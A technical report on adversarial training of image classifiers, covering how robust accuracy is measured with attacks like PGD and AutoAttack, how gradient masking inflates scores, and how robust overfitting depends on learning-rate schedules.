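# Adversarial training tricks for deep networks: which raise robust accuracy and which only appear to

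## How adversarial training works and how its success is measured

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. At every training step, an algorithm alters the current images so that the network does badly on them, and the network then learns from the altered images instead of the originals. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the version from which most later work starts. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it, such as stopping training earlier, decaying the learning rate differently, averaging the weights, augmenting the images and adding more of them. These changes usually come with a higher robustness score, but that doesn't necessarily mean the network is harder to fool. The score depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack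 makes the network look more robust than it is.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), described such inputs as indistinguishable from regular ones, and left open why a network that generalises well should fail on them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a method for making them that needs only one gradient computation. It used the method to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, assigned to a photograph, with an alteration too small to see. On handwritten digits, where the usual limit is much looser, Mądry and colleagues found that the same method cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

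The limit is part of the threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Two limits are most common in the literature. Under the ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value may move by at most ε. The usual ε for small photographs is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 (some papers write 0.031). Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed ε, usually 128/255 or 0.5, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an even spread allows a little over 2/255 each, while moving every value by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Scores under the two limits are therefore not comparable. In both cases the attacker normally has full access to the network, including its gradients.

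Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. The common version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Researchers score their models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because the test labels are not public. The usual ℓ∞ limit on ImageNet is 4/255.

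The networks are mostly residual networks, such as the small, 18-layer ResNet-18. Wide ResNets (WRNs) have more channels in each layer and are named by depth and then width, so a WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and a width multiplier of 10. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports 36 million parameters for the WRN-28-10 and 267 million for its largest model, a WRN-70-16.

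This report gives results as accuracies, in per cent, and differences between them in percentage points. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Some papers, including *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), give error rates instead. Accuracy is 100 minus the error rate, so a robust error of 43.2% is a robust accuracy of 56.8%.

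### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change, f the network and L the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that change. If the maximum loss for an image were close to zero, no change within the limit could make the network misclassify it.

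Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it climbs:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_\varepsilon \Big( \delta^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\, y\big) \Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection brings the change back inside the limit. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each component to the range [−ε, ε]. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255. Gowal and colleagues use ten steps (PGD-10) and found no significant benefit from more. They warn that using fewer than seven often causes gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them.

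The algorithm starts a training step by adding a random change, within the limit, to each image in the batch. It runs the network on the changed images and backpropagates the loss to the pixels without updating the weights. It then moves each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign and projects the change back inside the limit. It also clips the result to the valid brightness range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), so a pixel at 252 can rise by only 3. After the last PGD step, the algorithm holds the changes fixed, computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights. The next time an image is used, the search starts from a new random change.

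With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a pixel with an original value of 100 can end anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start moves it to 105 and the gradient there is positive, a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the first step moves it to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the second step would move it to 109, but the projection brings it back to the limit of 108. If the second gradient is negative instead, the pixel returns to 105. Such reversals happen because the best direction for one pixel depends on how all the others have moved.

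The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in 2014, computes the gradient once, at the unaltered image, and takes one full-size step: x + ε · sign(∇L). The pixel in the example moves straight to 108 or 92. FGSM works well when the loss is close to linear inside the limit and poorly when it curves. Its advantage over PGD is speed. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and adversarial training with PGD is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

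Danskin's theorem offers a mathematical reason to think the weight update is the right one. If the loss is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly, the gradient at that solution gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Neither condition holds here, since common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate solutions. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. The loss on adversarial training images fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses for each image clustered tightly. This led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

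The steady fall applies to training images. Gowal and colleagues repeat the weight update about 78,000 times in their basic setting, and robust accuracy on test images can peak well before the end, which is called robust overfitting. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

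### TRADES and the price of robustness

That price is the starting point for Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into two parts. One is the ordinary error on unaltered images. The other, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

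$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted class probabilities move when the image changes. It penalises any movement, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Because it does not use the correct label, it can also be used on unlabelled images. The inner search again uses PGD, starting from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image.

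The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the training will give up for stability. At β = 0 only ordinary training remains. As β grows without bound the best solution is a network that gives the same answer to every image, which is perfectly stable and useless. Zhang and colleagues, who write the weight as 1/λ, varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with PGD of 20 steps:

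| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Over the first stretch, robust accuracy rises by about 18 points while clean accuracy falls by 4. As β increases from 1 to 5, the model loses close to one point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. A TRADES model can therefore gain several points of robust accuracy just by increasing β, and a comparison that leaves out clean accuracy will not show the trade-off.

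### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. An attack tries only some of those changes. If one of them fools the network, the image is not robust. Otherwise it counts as robust, even though the attack may have missed a change that would have fooled the network. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at or above the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

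Computing the true robust accuracy is generally infeasible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that some images have no adversarial example, but the proofs usually cover far fewer images than are actually robust. Occasionally this bound comes close to the accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound. For one network trained for certification on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, list a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. They judged that, for datasets like CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, defences with such proofs could not yet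 compete with the robustness that adversarial training shows under attack.

The same network can score very differently depending on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Running PGD for longer soon stops helping much. The main TRADES model of Zhang and colleagues, a WRN-34-10 with β = 6, scored 56.61% under 20 steps and 56.43% under 1,000, a drop of only 0.18 points. Croce and Hein then used a different set of attacks to lower its score by another 3.35 points, to 53.08%.

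### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The set of attacks that found them is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run the same way on every model, with no settings for the user to tune. It has four components:

- APGD-CE: PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR: the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
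- Targeted FAB: a gradient-based search for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack: a random search of up to 5,000 queries that looks only at the network's output scores and never at a gradient.

The loss in the second attack, the difference of logits ratio, deals with a specific weakness of cross-entropy. If someone multiplies all of a network's raw class scores z by a thousand, its decisions stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The new loss divides one difference of scores by another, so the multiplication cancels:

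$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

The numerator is the score of the correct class y minus the score of the target class t, and the denominator uses the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks then fail on it. In practice the attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the earlier ones. The combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues is an extreme example. Its clean accuracy is 79.28%, and the four attacks, each run alone, left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The third attack, FAB, found no adversarial examples. Together the attacks left 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the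 original publication.

Even 18.50% was too high, because robust accuracy fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on this model with 30 random restarts instead of the one AutoAttack uses. Like any attack's result, an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though usually a much tighter one. In response, Croce and colleagues added a warning that AutoAttack prints when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do, and when it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

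RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of this work. It has separate rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and for different threat models, and its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. Each entry lists the paper, its venue, the architecture, clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and whether training used extra data. It also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has produced, and the reliability warning. In the paper's 2021 version, the top CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ was a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data, with 92.23% clean accuracy, 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% best known robust accuracy. RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are zero by construction, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem at test time, because no standard attack measures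 their robustness reliably.

*VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for listing no ordinarily trained networks, so the table doesn't show how much clean accuracy the robust ones gave up. Croce and colleagues observed that the best entries for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 were still variants of PGD adversarial training, improved by additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging. An entry usually combines several of these additions, so its single leaderboard score doesn't show how much each one contributed.

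## How gradient masking hides adversarial examples, and how to test for it

Measured robust accuracy can be too high simply because the attack stopped after too few steps. It can also be too high because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist.

In a truly robust network, no decision boundary comes within ε of the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary where it was and changes the gradient near the image. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plots how the loss changes along the gradient direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. The loss climbs quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less over the same distance in a robust one. In a masked network, it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so a full-size step overshoots the peak and lands where the loss is low. An adversarial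 example may lie just as close in another direction.

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking because each weight update lowers the loss on whatever examples the inner attack finds. A network can reach a low loss either by classifying correctly throughout the allowed region or by developing a loss surface that the inner attack searches poorly. Training on one-step attacks is the best-known cause of such a surface. Masking can also appear when training includes no attack. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained digit classifiers with clipped and noisy weight updates, a technique for protecting the privacy of the training data. Some settings of the clipping and noise masked the gradients as an unintended side effect.

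### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on it. Plain adversarial training was one of the two exceptions. The paper describes three forms of obfuscated gradients and a remedy for each.

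**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the network contains an operation without a useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 100, 101 and 102 all become 96, so a small change to a pixel at 101 has no effect and the derivative is zero. A value of 105 becomes 112. An attacker with an ε of 8/255 may raise the pixel from 101 to 105, but PGD has no gradient to follow.

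The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence, including the rounding, on the forward pass, but replaces the rounding on the backward pass with a similar function that has a usable derivative. The identity function works here because the rounded image is close to the original. The pixel at 101 then receives the gradient computed for a pixel at 96. If that gradient is positive, two steps of 2/255 take the pixel to 105, and the classifier receives 112.

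Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on the forward pass as well as the backward pass worked far less well, or not at all. They tested BPDA on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 was 50% under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA.

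**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time. If the defence transforms the image or drops neurons at random, a gradient computed from one draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average over the randomness, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f_\theta(t_i(x)),\, y)$$

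Here t is the random transformation and k is the number of draws per step. One defence randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against it, though they also had to fix an instability caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy then fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

**Exploding or vanishing gradients** arise when a defence runs a long iterative computation before classifying, such as "cleaning" the image by moving it towards the kind of image a generative model produces. Backpropagating through all the iterations is like backpropagating through a very deep network, and the gradient becomes too large or too small to use. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterising. If g is the cleaning step, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z), then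 searches over z instead of over the pixels. Because g doesn't change the images h produces, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient.

This only partly worked against Defense-GAN, a defence that cleans images of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative model's own outputs. A perfect cleaning step would have left these unchanged, but the actual step altered them. They then switched to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

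### When the class scores are too large

Most adversarial training tricks add no rounding, randomness or cleaning step, but even without them, large class scores are enough to make a network's gradients useless.

Take a network with three classes whose raw scores (logits) for some image are 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry. An attack that follows it lowers the correct score and raises the others. Multiplying all the network's scores by a positive constant leaves every prediction, and so every adversarial example, unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, the gradient changes:

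| Factor | Scores | Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Difference of logits ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | −2/3 |
| 10 | (30, 10, 0) | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) | −2/3 |
| 100 | (300, 100, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −2/3 |

With a factor of 100, the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³, so the computer stores zero. The probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1, and the whole gradient becomes zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays at its random starting point. The "robust accuracy" that PGD then measures is the accuracy on images with a little random noise, which is usually close to clean accuracy, even though true robust accuracy hasn't changed.

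A factor of 10 already weakens the attack partially. The gradient is tiny, which does no harm by itself because PGD under the ℓ∞ limit uses only the signs. But the gradient's entry for the correct class has rounded to zero, so the attack still pushes up the second-highest score and no longer pushes down the correct class's score.

This happened in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero and that PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same defence with 100 steps of PGD and different losses. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%, and its robust accuracy was 79.12% when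 the attack used cross-entropy. Robust accuracy was 40.07% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which subtracts the correct score from the highest wrong one. This loss contains no exponentials, so it doesn't underflow in this way.

AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss doesn't have this problem. The targeted version needs at least four classes, but for three the untargeted one is enough:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

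In the example, the numerator is 3 − 1 = 2 and the denominator is 3 − 0 = 3, so the loss is −2/3. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/300, which is also −2/3. The two networks have the same loss at every input, so they also have the same gradient with respect to the pixels. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and the gradient would be zero.

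Although DLR is scale-invariant, it can be a weaker attack loss than cross-entropy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence whose scores all tend towards the same value on unfamiliar inputs, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small and saturates the loss. On that defence, PGD left 20% robust accuracy with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide the scores by the gap between the highest two, which in the example gives (1.5, 0.5, 0) whatever the factor. They then multiply by a constant, chosen again at each step to keep the rounding error small. Their table has 14 CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ limit, not counting the one with vanishing gradients. On these 14, robust accuracy was between 0.6 and 3.2 points lower under their method than under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy. They attribute the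 difference to floating-point error, but rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, which may explain part of it.

Whatever the cause, a correction of up to 3 points is large enough to matter when researchers compare training tricks, and its size varies between networks. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a pre-trained network led one by Rice and colleagues by only 0.2 points (57.07% to 56.85%). Under the rescaled loss, it led by 1.4 points (55.09% to 53.66%).

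### Warning signs and what they miss

A few simple comparisons can reveal that an attack isn't working. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and Boenisch and colleagues give a longer checklist. Each item compares two attacks, one of which must do at least as well as the other if it works properly.

**A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** PGD takes many steps, but it could take FGSM's single step and stop, so it should never do worse. If FGSM fools the network on more images, PGD is probably stuck. The gradient at the image can also be useless when PGD is the stronger attack. Gomes trained a network on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255 and tested it at 8/255, where its accuracy was 77.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. A network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 had a much smaller gap, with 35.0% under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD. Gomes therefore also counts a very large gap between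 the two attacks as a warning sign.

**One sign of gradient masking is that an attack without gradients beats one with gradients.** AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is based on this sign. The sign also applies to transfer attacks, where the attacker makes adversarial examples on a similar network and tries them on the target. Croce and Hein tested Feature Scatter, a 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang. Its accuracy was 64.42% under PGD with cross-entropy, 59.12% under Square Attack and 36.64% under all of AutoAttack together.

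If the gradient attack does better than the gradient-free one, that again proves little, because finding adversarial examples without gradients is hard. On a network by Wang and Zhang from the same year, the gradient attack left 59.09% accuracy and Square Attack left 64.22%, so this comparison gave no sign of masking. AutoAttack then lowered accuracy to 29.35%. Other cases are milder. On handwritten digits, Square Attack was the strongest component of AutoAttack on eight of nine networks, including the plain adversarially trained one by Mądry and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy about 2 points more than PGD did. A gap of that size shows little more than that the gradient attack was imperfect.

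**Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε.** With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any useful classifier should have a robust accuracy of zero. In a related test, accuracy should fall clearly as ε grows, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. Gomes's FGSM-trained network fails this test, as its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when he doubled ε.

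A masked network can also pass these tests. Feature Scatter's accuracy fell to 0.0% when Gomes removed the perturbation limit. At 8/255, however, PGD left accuracy at 67.5% while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0%, so an attack that finds distant adversarial examples may still miss nearby ones.

**If more steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy**, the earlier figure was too high and the new one probably is too. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated an ensemble defence that had originally been tested with ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 48% after ten steps and 0% after a hundred. The useful check is to increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, but a flat curve may only mean that the attack is stuck. With a gradient of zero, a thousand steps give the same result as one. On some of the digit classifiers that Boenisch and colleagues trained with noisy updates, PGD's success rate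 levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. Earlier researchers had taken a similar plateau for robustness. Restarts help when the starting point was unlucky, but not when the loss gives no useful gradient from any starting point.

**Random search can find adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation limit. If any of them fools the network on an image that PGD counted as robust, PGD has failed. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because random changes are very inefficient in so many dimensions. If all 3,072 pixel values affected a CIFAR-10 classifier's score linearly and equally, moving each by ε in the worst direction would change the score 3,072 times as much as moving one. Choosing the directions at random would typically change it √3072, or about 55, times as much. The best of 100,000 random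 draws would achieve only about 8% of the worst case.

A network can pass all of these tests and still have adversarial examples that nobody has found. The tests compare attacks, so they provide no information when every attack fails on the same image. They are also easy to pass when an attack is weak, such as a black-box attack with too few queries.

### Putting a number on masking

The warning signs show only whether a network masks its gradients, and some of them require attacks that take a lot of computation. Gomes looked for measures that take less computation and show how strong the masking is. Two worked best. The first is the cosine similarity between the direction of the FGSM change and that of a ten-step PGD change, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The second is the average cosine similarity between the results of successive PGD iterations. If the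 gradient at the image is a good guide, PGD should rarely need to change direction. The size of the gradient and the error made by treating the network as linear also tracked masking, but less well.

| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM–PGD similarity at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on PGD examples, ε = 8/255 | 0.72 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM examples, ε = 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
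| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 67.5 | 39.0 |
| GAIRAT | 0.68 | 66.5 | 58.5 |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The similarity separates the FGSM-trained network and Feature Scatter from the network trained on PGD examples. But the ordinarily trained network in the last row scores as low as the worst masked one, although PGD breaks it completely. The similarity measures how much the loss surface bends around the image. Bending accompanies masking in defended networks, but it also occurs in networks that don't resist attacks, so a low similarity means little without the accuracies next to it.

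Gomes's measure, which compares the directions of FGSM and PGD, makes the opposite error on GAIRAT and misses the masking. GAIRAT is a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near a class boundary. Its similarity score matches that of an ordinary adversarially trained network with extra data, which scored 59.0% under PGD and 57.0% under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy 8 points further than PGD did. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) traces GAIRAT's apparent robustness to the scale problem and describes how rescaling the logits during the attack gives PGD a stronger gradient. FGSM and PGD both use the cross-entropy loss in Gomes's measure, so a weakness of that loss affects both, and their directions can still agree.

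His evidence is also limited. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images, and the preprint still contains drafting notes. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so each must be compared with the value from a robust network of the same type.

Pintor and colleagues take a different approach and monitor the attack while it runs. They define six indicators, each tied to a particular failure and a repair:

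| The indicator fires when | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over random changes |
| The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
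| The result fools a stand-in network but not the real one | Attack every part of the defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose another loss |

The third failure is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. Such differences between implementations motivated AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use in *Evaluating the Evaluators* to rank existing attack implementations by how close to optimal they are under identical conditions.

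Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator fired in every original evaluation. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and 9% or lower for all seven defences under the repaired attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a network to produce saturated outputs, is a clear case of the scale problem. Its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities. No indicator fired for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one when they were attacked with a sound version of PGD.

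The sixth indicator is harder to interpret on networks that other researchers consider properly tested. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version of PGD, with no limit on perturbation size, against six published defences, most of them from RobustBench. It failed on at least two of ten images for each defence, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. However, Gomes ran a different unlimited PGD against three of these defences and reduced the accuracy of all three to 0.0%. The outcome therefore depends on how the unlimited attack is set up, and a failure far from the image doesn't prove that the attack also misses adversarial examples within 8/255.

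Pintor and colleagues state that triggering none of the six indicators doesn't establish robustness. They compare this to software testing, which removes known faults but doesn't show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks share a difficulty: when an attack fails, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove it by modifying the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. Their binarisation test works on one image at a time:

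1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region around the image, and at least one point on its edge.
2. Run all the points through the network up to the layer before the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, "inside" and "edge", until it separates the points perfectly. Skip the image if this is impossible.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

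The image itself belongs to the "inside" class, so every edge point is an adversarial example within the limit. The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test replaces only the last layer, so the other layers should obstruct the attack much as before. The new layer's outputs have the same range as the old layer's, so that the test doesn't accidentally fix a scale problem.

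Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, all of which turned out to have flawed evaluations, and it flagged 11 of them. For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had yet broken, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The code had left some of the network's normalisation statistics free to change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

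The two misses had different causes. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the network's predicted class instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected a misclassification. The modified network classifies every starting image correctly, so its predicted class is always the correct class and the test can't reveal the error. The other miss was Feature Scatter, where the test was too easy. Random sampling alone found the planted examples on more than 75% of the images.

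Adding inside points makes the test harder, and adding edge points makes it easier. A poor attack passes if the test is too easy, and a good attack may fail if it is too hard, because the planted example can be harder to find than a natural one. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest setting, relaxing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random search. If random search does about as well, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is good.

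If a defence's evaluation fails the test, it gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove the defence is weak. An attack that fails the test can still break a defence. For four of the defences, the stronger attacks that had broken them still scored below 0.95, so an even stronger attack on them may exist. An evaluation must pass the test to be trustworthy, but passing isn't enough, because an attack can find the planted example and still miss a natural one.

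## Learning curves: robust overfitting, early stopping and learning-rate schedules

Even under a sound attack, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network depends on when in training it is measured. Training usually lasts between a few dozen and a few hundred epochs (passes through the training images), and the network can be much less robust at the end than it was halfway through. Rice and colleagues measured this loss in 2020 and found that plain adversarial training matched methods that had looked clearly better if they kept an earlier copy of the network.

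### The fall after the first learning-rate drop

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Throughout training, they recorded clean and robust accuracy on the training and test images. They measured robust accuracy with the same attack they used for training, PGD-10 with a step size of 2/255.

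For a WRN-28-10, robust test accuracy jumps when the learning rate first drops and peaks at 56.8% shortly afterwards. It then declines for most of the remaining epochs and averages 48.6% over the last five. Robust accuracy on the training images rises throughout training, and clean test accuracy is 86.1% at the robust peak and 86.6% at the end, so neither measure shows the drop in robust test accuracy.

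The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best to final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 to 90.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 to 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 to 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 to 89.0 |
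| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 to 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 to 60.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 to 49.5 |

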